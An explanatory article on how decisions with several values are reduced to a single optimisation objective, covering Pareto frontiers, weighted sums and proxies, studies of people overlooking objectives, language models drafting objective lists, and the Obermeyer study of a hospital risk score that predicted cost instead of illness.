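# Turning decisions with several values into problems a computer can solve: what gets left out, and how people can see it

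## How a decision with several values becomes a problem a computer can solve

Decisions that affect many people usually serve several values. An agency that runs a hydroelectric reservoir wants to generate electricity, supply water to the farms downstream, and keep the lake low enough not to flood the towns on its shore. A transplant service tries to save lives, treat patients fairly, and keep costs down. A value is something the people concerned care about in a decision, whether or not anyone has measured it. When someone expresses a value as a quantity to raise or lower, such as megawatt-hours generated or deaths per year, it also becomes an objective.

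Organisations use computers for decisions with several values when there are too many options to compare by hand, or when the same decision comes up thousands of times. An optimiser is a program that searches a set of options for the best one. A learning algorithm adjusts a model step by step to improve its score on some measure. Both usually need a single number to maximise or minimise, so somebody has to turn the several values into one number. Any step in that process is a reduction. Economists, operations researchers and computer scientists have studied reductions since at least the 1960s, mostly under the names multi-objective optimisation and multi-criteria decision analysis. A reduction can result in a dropped value, which is a value that people hold but that has little or no effect on what the model chooses.

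### Why one number

With one objective, any two options can be ranked, because either one scores higher or they tie. Adding a second objective can make the ranking fail, because one option may do better on electricity and the other on flooding. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the difference between a complete ordering and a partial one. Under a partial ordering, identifying the best option requires further information about priorities. An optimiser must decide whether to keep each new candidate or go back to the old one, and it can always do this if each has a single score to compare.

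In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, the number to increase is called the reward. For the reservoir, a designer might set a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for power output and a negative reward for every period in which the farms go short. The designer then trains the system, watches what it does, and changes the numbers if the behaviour looks wrong. Hayes and colleagues object that the designer sees only the results of the rewards tried, and that engineers end up making trade-offs that a government should make. They cite two studies of an industrial clutch that has to engage quickly and smoothly. The first used one hand-built reward and got acceptable results. The second compared several ways of combining the two aims and found some that did better.

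A decision is also hard to explain afterwards from a single number. If a household robot breaks a vase, its owner might learn that swerving would have scored 3.451 points less, but not that it carried a slightly higher risk of hitting the dog.

### Pareto-efficient options and the frontier

Some options can be ruled out without deciding which value matters more. In their Leiden University lecture notes, *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, Emmerich and Deutz (2025) compare four cars: a VW Beetle at €3,000 with a top speed of 120 km/h, a BMW at €50,000 and 210 km/h, a Lincoln limousine at €60,000 and 130 km/h, and a Ferrari at €100,000 and 232 km/h. A buyer who cares about price and speed can rule out the Lincoln, because the BMW is both cheaper and faster. Among the other three, each faster car costs more, and the figures don't show how much speed is worth paying for.

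An option is Pareto-efficient when no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In symbols, let z₁(x), …, zₘ(x) be the scores of option x on m objectives, where higher is better. Then x* is Pareto-efficient if no available x has zᵢ(x) ≥ zᵢ(x*) for every i and zⱼ(x) > zⱼ(x*) for at least one j. The frontier is the set of all Pareto-efficient options, here the Beetle, the BMW and the Ferrari.

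Emmerich and Deutz then add a third objective, length. The Lincoln is eight metres long and the next longest car, the Ferrari, is five, so the Lincoln joins the frontier for a buyer who also wants a big car. Except in exact ties, adding an objective never removes an efficient option, and it may bring in new ones. Conversely, leaving out an objective can make the options that serve it best look plainly inferior, and an analyst may discard them before anyone argues about weights.

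### Six reductions and three plans

Suppose a town has one plot of land and two objectives, homes (counted in hundreds) and park (in hectares). Plan A builds 1,000 homes and no park, so it scores (10, 0). Plan C builds ten hectares of park and no homes, so it scores (0, 10). Plan B builds 400 homes and four hectares of park but loses some land to the road between them, so it scores (4, 4). The three plans cost the same. All are Pareto-efficient, since B has more park than A and more homes than C.

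| Reduction | What the computer solves | Choice among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one objective | maximise z₁(x) | A for homes, C for park |
| Substitute a proxy | maximise q(x), a measurable stand-in | whichever plan scores highest on q |
| Weighted sum | maximise w₁z₁(x) + … + wₘzₘ(x), every w above 0 | A or C, never B |
| Convert into money | maximise p₁z₁(x) + … + pₘzₘ(x) − cost(x), each p a price per unit | A or C, never B |
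| Limits on all objectives but one | maximise z₁(x), subject to z₂(x) ≥ ε₂, …, zₘ(x) ≥ εₘ | B, with a floor of 3 |
| Strict priority order | maximise z₁(x); among the options that tie, maximise z₂(x); and so on | A if homes come first, C if park does |

Keeping only one objective is the crudest of these methods, and it is the default when developers train a predictive model on a single outcome (the target). Under strict priority, objectives after the first only break ties, though the method looks less crude because every objective appears in the formula. If a fourth plan offered 990 homes and nine hectares of park, strict priority for homes would still choose plan A.

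A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of a value that is hard to measure. Hectares of park may already be a proxy, because residents want somewhere to walk and sit, and ten hectares beside a motorway would score as well as ten hectares by a river.

The weighted sum multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results, which fixes an exchange rate between them. With weights of 0.6 for homes and 0.4 for park, a hundred homes are worth one and a half hectares, however many of either the plan already has. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a trade-off the same way, as how much must be gained on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. Some people hold that certain values have no exchange rate.

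Adding up outcomes by their value in money is a weighted sum in which the prices are the weights. Hayes and colleagues note that when the objectives are goods traded on an open market, this total is usually an adequate measure of what the decision-maker wants. Years of life and clean air have no such market, so an official has to choose their prices, and any benefit without a price adds nothing to the total.

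For years, GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put a dollar figure on the lives its rules saved and the illnesses they prevented. In January 2026 it stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone in its analysis of a rule on power-plant turbines, arguing that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026) objects that the new analysis counts only the costs to industry. The agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, replied to critics that "EPA will still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits", according to ABC News (2026). Even if it does, leaving those lives out of the total has the same effect as valuing them at zero. Uncertainty about their value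 is a good reason to print a range instead.

In *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, HM Treasury asks officials for a balanced judgement that covers "unmonetisable" costs and benefits as well as priced ones. Effects described in words may still carry less weight than a number. The year before, HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) listed an over-emphasis on benefit-cost ratios among the complaints it had heard.

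### Why no weights pick plan B

If homes have weight w₁ and the park has weight w₂, and the weights add up to 1, then A scores 10w₁, C scores 10w₂, and B scores 4w₁ + 4w₂, which is 4. The average of A's and C's scores is 5, so the better of the two scores at least 5 and beats B whatever the weights are.

A plot of homes against park shows the same thing. The straight line from A to C passes through (5, 5), and B lies below it. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a ruler across the plot, at an angle set by the weights, until it touches the last available option. That option can be A or C, but never B, because B lies below the line between them. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, calls points like B unsupported. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) makes the same geometric argument about language models whose developers combine several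 rewards with fixed weights.

The effect can also occur with more than three options. Emmerich and Deutz consider a rectangular field that should enclose as much area as possible with as little fencing as possible. A square of any size is Pareto-efficient. Yet with equal weights the score has no maximum, because beyond a certain size each extra metre of side adds more area than fence. If the length of the sides is capped, intermediate sizes still never score best. Having no field scores best when the cap is below four units, and the largest allowed field does when the cap is above four.

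Weighted sums can reasonably be defended when a choice is repeated. A town that faced the same choice every year could alternate between A and C, for an average of (5, 5), which is better than B on both counts. Hayes and colleagues explain that if people care about averages over many runs, random mixtures of the options a weighted sum can find are enough to match the whole frontier. They add that patients would probably object to a doctor who picked their medicine at random. The town has only one plot, so it can't average over repeated choices, and picking A or C at random would give it an even chance of a large park instead of a certain four hectares.

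This bears on a dispute among reinforcement-learning researchers about whether a single reward is general enough for any task. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton acknowledged that there can be several objectives, but argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them. In reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that maximising such a total does not cover every case, and plan B supports that reply. Developers keep using weighted sums partly for practical reasons. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used PPO, a standard training algorithm, to test formulas that can in principle reach the hollow parts of a frontier, and found that they consistently made performance worse.

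Limits do allow B to be chosen. If the goal is to maximise homes with at least three hectares of park, A is ruled out and B wins because C offers no homes. B is also the only plan that scores at least 3 on both objectives. But the choice of minimum is a judgement too, and the result is sensitive to it. If the minimum rises to five hectares of park, only C qualifies, and if it rises to 5 on both objectives, no plan does.

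### Scales and weights

With the earlier weights of 0.6 for homes and 0.4 for park, A scores 6 and B and C each score 4, so the town builds homes. If the park is measured in acres instead, C's ten hectares become 24.7 acres and its score becomes 0.4 × 24.7, or about 9.9, against 6 for A. The town now gets a park, although the plans and weights haven't changed. A weight means nothing apart from the unit it multiplies, which is one reason, as Ceyhan notes, that people find weights hard to set and to read.

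Changing the units cannot make B win, because it has the same effect as changing the weights, but changing the shape of the rating scale can. A rating scale is the rule that converts a raw measurement into points before the weights apply, and it need not be a straight line. Emmerich and Deutz give the example of a car's top speed, where going beyond about 180 km/h adds little to a driver's satisfaction. Suppose the town rates both objectives by the square root of the score, so that the first homes and the first hectares count for most. With the 60/40 weights, A now gets about 1.9, C about 1.3 and B 2, so B wins. The person who chooses the curve may have as much influence as the person who sets the weights, though people tend to argue less about the curve.

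Putting all objectives on a common scale helps with differing units, but it can exaggerate small differences. The UK government's guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the best option on each criterion 100 points and the worst 0. A family choosing a car might give safety a large weight because it matters greatly to them. But if all the cars are about equally safe, the scale stretches a trivial difference across the full 100 points, and the large weight can make that difference decide the choice. The guide therefore requires "swing weighting". People first give a weight of 100 to the criterion where the gap between the best and worst options matters most, then weight each other criterion by comparing its gap with that one.

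Small shifts in the weights can still change which option wins. In the guide's worked example, one option leads its rival by 85 to 78.5 when the four weights are 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, but the rival leads by 83 to 82.5 when they are 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent. People also do not adjust their weights well when ranges change. In their review of the evidence, *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) list this among the biases that are difficult to correct, and recommend swing weighting to counter it.

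Developers who train language models on several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and another for the right format, face the same problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if they add the rewards and then standardise the total, a reward that varies much more from answer to answer leaves the other with almost no influence on training. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that answers with the same total also produce the same training signal, whatever mixture of rewards made up that total. With equal weights, the town's plans A and C would be indistinguishable. *GDPO* (2026) addresses the problem by standardising each reward separately, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, before adding them.

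### How a value drops out

There are five ways for a value to lose its effect on the result.

- Nobody names it. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that people often work from a short list of objectives and overlook important ones, and that this too is hard to correct. Their advice is to prompt for more objectives and to ask groups as well as individuals.
- Somebody names it, but nobody measures it, or nobody turns the measurement into the unit of the sum. The EPA's health benefits went this way.
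- A proxy replaces it. The computer then improves the proxy, and the value follows only as far as the two move together. People also tend to give a proxy more weight than they would give the value behind it, according to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt.
- The time horizon cuts it off. This can happen abruptly, when a model counts outcomes for a fixed number of years and then stops. It can also happen by discounting, which shrinks later benefits. At a constant 3.5 per cent a year, a benefit fifty years away counts for about 18 pence in the pound. Reinforcement learning commonly multiplies reward by a factor below 1 for each step into the future, and with a factor of 0.9 a reward fifty steps away keeps about half of one per cent of its size. HM Treasury's 2025 review proposed looking again at the British discount rate so that projects with long-term benefits get a fair assessment.
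- A scale or a weight leaves it without effect. The value is in the formula, has a number and perhaps even a respectable weight, and still never changes which option wins.

The last of these is the hardest to spot from the formula alone. An auditor who reads the town's weighted sum will see that park has a weight of 40 per cent, but has to compute the scores to discover that the winning plan has no park.

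### When people can judge the trade-off

People can judge a trade-off before, during or after the optimisation. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) uses a standard classification that calls these three kinds of method a priori, interactive and a posteriori.

Judging beforehand means setting weights, prices, floors or a priority order, and then accepting what the computer returns. One way to get the numbers is preference elicitation, in which people answer structured questions that show how they trade objectives against each other. An analyst might show them pairs of options, ask which they prefer, and look for weights that reproduce their answers. Judging beforehand takes little work to run and suits decisions that come up many times a day. However, people have to commit themselves before they know what the options are, so a councillor who sets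 60/40 weights cannot know that the result will be a plot with no park.

When a person gives their judgements during the optimisation, the computer proposes an option, the person reacts, and the computer tries again. In an older method called NIMBUS, the person sorts the objectives into those to improve, those to improve up to some level, those to keep as they are, those that may get worse down to a limit, and those free to change. In other methods, the person states the result they want on each objective. Suppose a councillor asks for 500 homes and five hectares, which no plan offers. The computer looks for the plan whose worst shortfall is smallest. Plans A and C each fall short by 5 on one objective, and plan B falls short by 1 on both, so the computer proposes B immediately.

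Ceyhan, who works at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, uses a language model to translate requests in ordinary words into weights, limits or wishes of this kind. The model made mistakes in a trial on past courier assignments, and Ceyhan concludes that users need to be able to see and correct the numbers. In the comparison with older methods, a language model stood in for the decision-maker, so the comparison doesn't show how well people would do.

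When people judge afterwards, the computer first works out the frontier, or a good sample of it, and they then choose from that. The council would see A, B and C side by side and could pick B without giving a weight to anything. Hayes and colleagues favour this for reservoirs, where many groups have a stake and a local council or government has to reach a collective decision. It takes more computing. One way to map a frontier is to solve the problem repeatedly with different limits, and Emmerich and Deutz point out that the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The frontier may also be too large for anyone to take in, so researchers have developed methods for thinning out frontiers and displaying them. It still leaves out any value that nobody listed as an objective.

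## Experiments on whether people notice a missing objective

Value-focused thinking, which Ralph Keeney set out in the 1990s, is a method decision analysts use to draw up the list of objectives. People work out what they care about before they look at any options. An analyst might ask them for a wish list describing a perfect outcome, and then ask why each item matters. If a student wants to learn more only because it would raise her salary, knowledge is a means objective and salary is a fundamental one, wanted for its own sake. For another student, knowledge may be a fundamental objective. Only fundamental objectives should go into the final scoring, because a sum that includes both the means and the end counts the same benefit twice.

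People would not need help finding missing objectives if they could write down everything they want. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested whether they can.

### Listing objectives from memory

Bond and colleagues use "objective" for anything a person wants from a decision, whether or not anyone could measure it. They asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in decisions they had recently made or were still making. Each student then received a master list of about thirty possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and marked which of those matched something they had already written. The researchers counted a ticked item with no match as missed.

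| Decision | Students | Ticked as relevant (average) | Already on own list | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme, already chosen | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 (56%) |
| Weekend executive MBA, already chosen | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 (54%) |
| Summer internship, still to choose | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 (53%) |

The internship group had a week to think, a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people, but they still missed about as many objectives as the others.

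Students often missed objectives that they considered important. In the first study, 10 per cent had not listed the objective they later ranked first, and 71 per cent had left out at least one of their top five. Students might have ranked their own ideas higher out of pride, so in the second study the researchers waited a week before asking for the ranking, when students would be less sure which ideas had been their own. The figures rose to 35 and 79 per cent. The internship students rated each objective from 1 to 9, giving an average of 6.8 to those they had missed and 7.4 to those they had listed.

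Keeney had seen something similar as a consultant. In 1995 he began helping the disk-drive maker Seagate set objectives for a new software company. He interviewed twelve executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories such as customers, shareholders and society, and sent each of them a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, of which the average executive had named 14, or 36 per cent. Only one executive had named an objective to do with society. The 36 per cent is less reliable than the student figures because it assumes that all 39 objectives mattered to every executive. The group agreed that they did when Keeney presented the list, but the executives did not mark privately which objectives mattered to them.

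### What helps people list more

People tend to list several objectives of one kind and skip other kinds altogether. In a follow-up paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) sorted each master list from the first study into four categories. Students in that study had named an average of 2.6 objectives in their best category and 0.6 in their worst. If they had missed objectives at random, the expected averages would have been 1.8 and 1.4.

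Category headings made people's lists of objectives longer and more detailed, but not more complete. In an experiment with 158 MBA students, those given headings such as "personal costs" listed an average of 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those without headings. Yet when the students saw the master list, both groups found they had missed an average of 7.9 objectives. A third group, who started with four examples, missed 10.8. Three of the examples concerned reputation or ranking, which may have kept the students thinking about that subject.

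Telling people that their list was incomplete had a larger effect. In another experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship, and the researchers then gave each student one of six instructions. Five of these began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt.

| Instruction after the first list | Objectives added (average) | Students who added any |
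|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning alone led students to add 2.2 more objectives than a plain request to review did, a difference of about one standard deviation. Adding headings to the warning made no reliable further difference. But these figures are counts of what students wrote down, and the earlier experiment with headings showed that a longer list can leave out just as much.

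For groups, Bond and colleagues advise each member to list objectives alone and try to double the list before any discussion, because hearing other people's ideas can distract members from their own.

### Did the master list remind people or persuade them?

A student who ticks "personal growth potential" may have wanted it already, or may just think it sounds good. If students ticked most objectives only because the list suggested them, the studies provide little evidence about forgetting.

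As a check on this, Bond and colleagues added two comparison items at the rating stage of the internship study. An invented objective, mentoring other employees, scored 2.9 out of 9. Improving one's communication skills, which only five students had ticked, scored 4.7. Both scores are well below the 6.8 for missed objectives, so the students weren't giving everything high marks. But this doesn't rule out suggestion. Students had ticked the missed objectives, whereas most hadn't ticked communication skills and none could have ticked mentoring, which wasn't on the master list. The ratings would differ in this way whatever had led to the ticks. A better test would have put several invented objectives on the master list and counted how many people claimed them.

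An experiment in the follow-up gives better evidence, although it had only twenty participants, all doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic. They listed their objectives, then tried again under broad headings such as "personal objectives after graduating", which named no particular objective. Then they saw the master list. On average, they ticked 12.3 items that were missing from their first lists, but they had already written down 2.9 of these at the second try. The master list therefore cannot have suggested roughly a quarter of the missed objectives. The students could have forgotten the other three quarters, or the list could have suggested them. They rated the objectives they added almost as highly as those they listed at first, 7.3 against 7.7. The 295 internship students also rated their additions highly, but the warning had told them that overlooked objectives are just as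 important as the others, so their ratings are weaker evidence.

The size of the gap also depends on how finely the researchers divided the master list. The internship list had separate entries for a prestigious internship, a respected company and a better CV, so a student who forgot about prestige could miss all three. Many entries were means objectives, and forgetting one of those does less harm if the student listed the end it serves. Other errors made the gap look smaller, because students were generous in matching their own words to the master list. One counted a multicultural group of coworkers as a match for meeting senior managers. "Over half" is therefore a rough figure, but the evidence that people forget some objectives they care about is fairly strong.

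### Showing people a model's trade-offs

A design team might also show people how a model trades one objective against another, and hope that they notice anything wrong. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) describes an interface that shows such trade-offs. The researchers used US court records to train models that predict whether a defendant will re-offend within two years. One slider traded two kinds of mistake against each other: flagging people who would not re-offend, and missing people who would. A second control let users move along a frontier between total errors and disparity between two groups. To measure disparity, the researchers computed the difference between the groups in the number of each kind of mistake, and took the larger difference. For Black and white defendants, cutting the disparity from 158 to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651.

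The researchers recruited 301 people online and analysed answers from 286. About a third had no interface, and the rest saw the results as coloured dots or as text. On two questions about trade-offs, people without the interface got 37 per cent right, those with dots 56 per cent and those with text 66 per cent. Participants disagreed widely about which model to use. About 22 per cent chose the one with the least disparity, 17 per cent chose the one with the fewest errors, and the rest chose something in between. Nearly half changed how much they trusted such predictions, with roughly equal numbers gaining and losing trust. One who lost trust said that the settings "can be adjusted to create almost any type of results desired by researchers".

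The group without an interface had no other explanation of the trade-offs, so the comparison shows only that the interface was better than nothing. The experiment provides little evidence about whether people notice missing objectives, because Yu and colleagues fixed the objectives beforehand. Nobody could trade errors against what detention does to a defendant's job or children, and participants could score well on the comprehension questions without ever wondering what a third slider might have represented. Yu and colleagues also interviewed six criminal-justice experts, who understood the trade-offs easily, but did not test the interface with designers.

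### Language models as aids for listing objectives

Few new decisions come with a master list of objectives, but a language model can write one in seconds. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert asked GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, for objectives in six decisions for which decision analysts had already published lists. For each decision, they used a simple prompt and a longer one that explained nine properties Keeney looks for in a set of objectives, including completeness, measurability and lack of overlap. They scored the twelve lists from 1 to 7 on each property, and at least one author of each original paper reviewed the scores.

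The lists were easy to understand (median score 6.25) but far from complete (median 2.75). For the evacuation of large buildings, the model produced twenty objectives from each prompt, and none covered risks to rescuers or the effect on friends and relatives. The lists for automated driving omitted speed and comfort. The lists for military energy policy scored much higher on completeness, at 6 and 5.5, possibly because the analysts had taken their objectives from public documents that may also have been in the model's training data.

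Better prompting improved other properties of the lists more than their completeness. For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert added Keeney's techniques for drawing out objectives and had the model revise its list after an expert critique. The revised lists were shorter, with six objectives each, and the objectives overlapped much less. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 for cybersecurity but fell from 5 to 4.5 for drug development.

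These scores measure agreement with experts, who may have missed things themselves, and nobody took the same test unaided. Keeney judged the two evacuation lists "better than most individuals could create", though unfit for a formal analysis. Other models available in 2025 gave broadly similar results. Much stronger ones have appeared since, and the low scores are a poor guide to what the newer models would leave out.

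Simon and Siebert recommend that people write their own list before looking at the model's, and that an expert then merge and prune the two. Writing their own list first fits the finding that examples can narrow people's thinking. Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also found ChatGPT and DeepSeek useful for collecting and organising criteria, though both models made errors throughout the decision process. *CritLens* (2026) describes a tool that lets people search a model's list of criteria for gaps and delete any criteria the model made up.

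Suggestion may be a bigger problem with a chatbot than with a printed list, because a chatbot can argue for an objective. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people spent up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, discussing a dilemma between personal advancement and a commitment to someone close to them. Their stated priorities moved temporarily towards personal concerns, compared with those of people who read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. In an experiment with 470 participants, Göldi, Ungar and Guntuku (2026) had a language model write goals for people from their own reflections. The model's goals scored 2.26 standard deviations higher than self-written ones on a standard checklist for well-formed goals, but people's sense of ownership was 1.38 standard deviations lower. An objective that someone accepts from a chatbot may therefore be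 weaker evidence of what they value than one they thought of alone.

### From students to design teams

A team building a model has months to work, several members and possibly users who complain. Pooling lists helps, as it did at Seagate. But a pooled list still depends on who takes part, and if one executive had been away, Seagate's would have had nothing about society. The students were also listing their own wishes, whereas people who design a model for hospitals or courts have to list the wishes of patients or defendants, which is probably harder.

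Neither the listing studies nor the interface study tested whether people can tell that something is wrong from the choices of a working model with one objective removed. Doctors and judges who receive only a model's recommendations would have to notice a missing objective in roughly this way. Bond and colleagues also acknowledge having no direct evidence that an incomplete list of objectives leads to worse decisions.

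A value can be left out of a model even when people remember it. Bond and colleagues expect analysts to shorten a good list, and give an example in which five of thirty objectives reach the formal analysis. A company team can also list a value but train a model to predict something else, because that is what its records contain.

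## A US hospital programme that predicted cost instead of illness

Hospitals and insurers in the United States run care management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. Enrolled patients get a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. Places are expensive, so many health systems buy a risk score to help them choose patients. By industry estimates, commercial scores of this kind are used to assess about 200 million people a year.

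In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used scores. Its stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, but the model behind it predicted the total cost of each patient's medical care in the coming year. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

Predicting cost was the result of two simplifications. Ideally, a hospital would give places to the patients whom the programme would help most. That requires estimating how each patient would do with and without the programme, which is hard, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The makers of the scores then use cost as a proxy for need.

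### Why cost looked like a good target

Insurers already record what they pay for each patient, and sicker patients generally cost more. The programme is also meant partly to save money. The score's maker followed common practice in predicting cost. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used scores, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies have built similar models.

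Cost measures the care people receive, which can be less than the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. The gap was still $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

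Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The researchers don't estimate how much each cause contributes.

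Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately tends to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient. The programme's model did this even though it did not use race as an input.

### Illness at equal scores

The researchers used records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

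Checking the score against cost would have revealed little wrong. Black and white patients with equal scores went on to have roughly equal costs, which satisfies one common test of fairness. In the top 5 per cent of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

The results were very different when the researchers compared the score with illness. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and kidney failure, more anaemia and higher cholesterol than white patients with the same score. These measurements strengthen the evidence that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because a count of conditions leaves out undiagnosed ones and treats mild and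 severe cases alike.

To estimate how many places in the programme this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real model probably couldn't achieve this, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, and a model has to predict them.

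### Changing only the target

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the same data, each with a different target, and tested them on the rest. None of the models used race as an input. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
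|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models was the best at predicting its own target. People therefore cannot use accuracy to choose the target, because they need a target before they can measure accuracy. Someone has to decide how much the programme is meant to treat the sickest patients and how much it is meant to save money, which is a value judgement even if a technical team makes it while preparing data. A British score for liver transplants involves a similar judgement, because it counts survival only up to five years.

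Total cost was a doubtful choice even for saving money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home. Compared with the model trained on total cost, the model trained on avoidable cost found more of the illness and more of the spending that the programme could prevent, and its top group had about 50% more Black patients. It was worse only at finding patients with high total costs.

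Doctors had a chance to correct the score, because they saw information from patients' records before deciding whom to enrol. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 per cent. Eligibility rules and other administrative matters also affected enrolment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the doctors' judgement. Still, it gives little reason to expect that people who work with a model's recommendations will restore a value the model leaves out.

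### What happened after the study

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company that made the score. The company repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then changed the model's target to an index that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The researchers and the company planned to include an improved target in a future version.

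The published study did not name the product or its maker, and eight of the largest US health insurers declined to comment on it, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. New York's regulators identified the product as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. They wrote to UnitedHealth that the results were "unlawful in New York" whether or not they were intentional, and told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

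Some researchers continued to use cost as the target. *Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health* (2022) tested a model on 61,850 people with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The model combined insurance claims with data on people's social circumstances to find those with the highest future spending. If some groups in that population also receive less care than they need, the social data will not fix the problem with predicting cost, because more accurate predictions of spending will reproduce that gap more closely.

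### How a company team chose its targets

Obermeyer and colleagues studied a finished score, so they say little about how its maker chose the target. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe such choices as they happened. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce company. The research produced more than fifty interviews and four hundred pages of notes.

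The paper follows a project for a subsidiary, referred to as CarCorp, that collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp's managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and from there they settled on a definition: a good lead was a person the dealer could finance.

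Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the team first planned to predict which dealer would finance which person. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads that year, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, and dealers had little incentive to do so. The data scientists said the plan was impossible without that information.

The team turned to credit scores, which strongly affect approval. US law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent. It had approximate ranges for about 10 per cent of its leads, and hoped to predict the ranges for the rest. But its suppliers divided the scale differently: one might report 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. Business analysts then proposed predicting only whether someone scored above 500, because market research and word of mouth indicated that this greatly improved a person's chances.

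Many people were in the range from 476 to 525, which could fall on either side of the cutoff. The models did barely better than chance, and adding free tax data by postcode did not improve them. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but couldn't tell whether it would help without buying it. The company halted the project two months later.

The goal of matching people with a car they wanted was dropped early. Replacing dealers' decisions with credit scores removed the differences between dealers, and with them the chance that a person with a score of 480 might find one willing to lend. The borrowers' own interests were never an objective. Economists use the term "omitted payoff" for a value that matters to a decision but is missing from the target.

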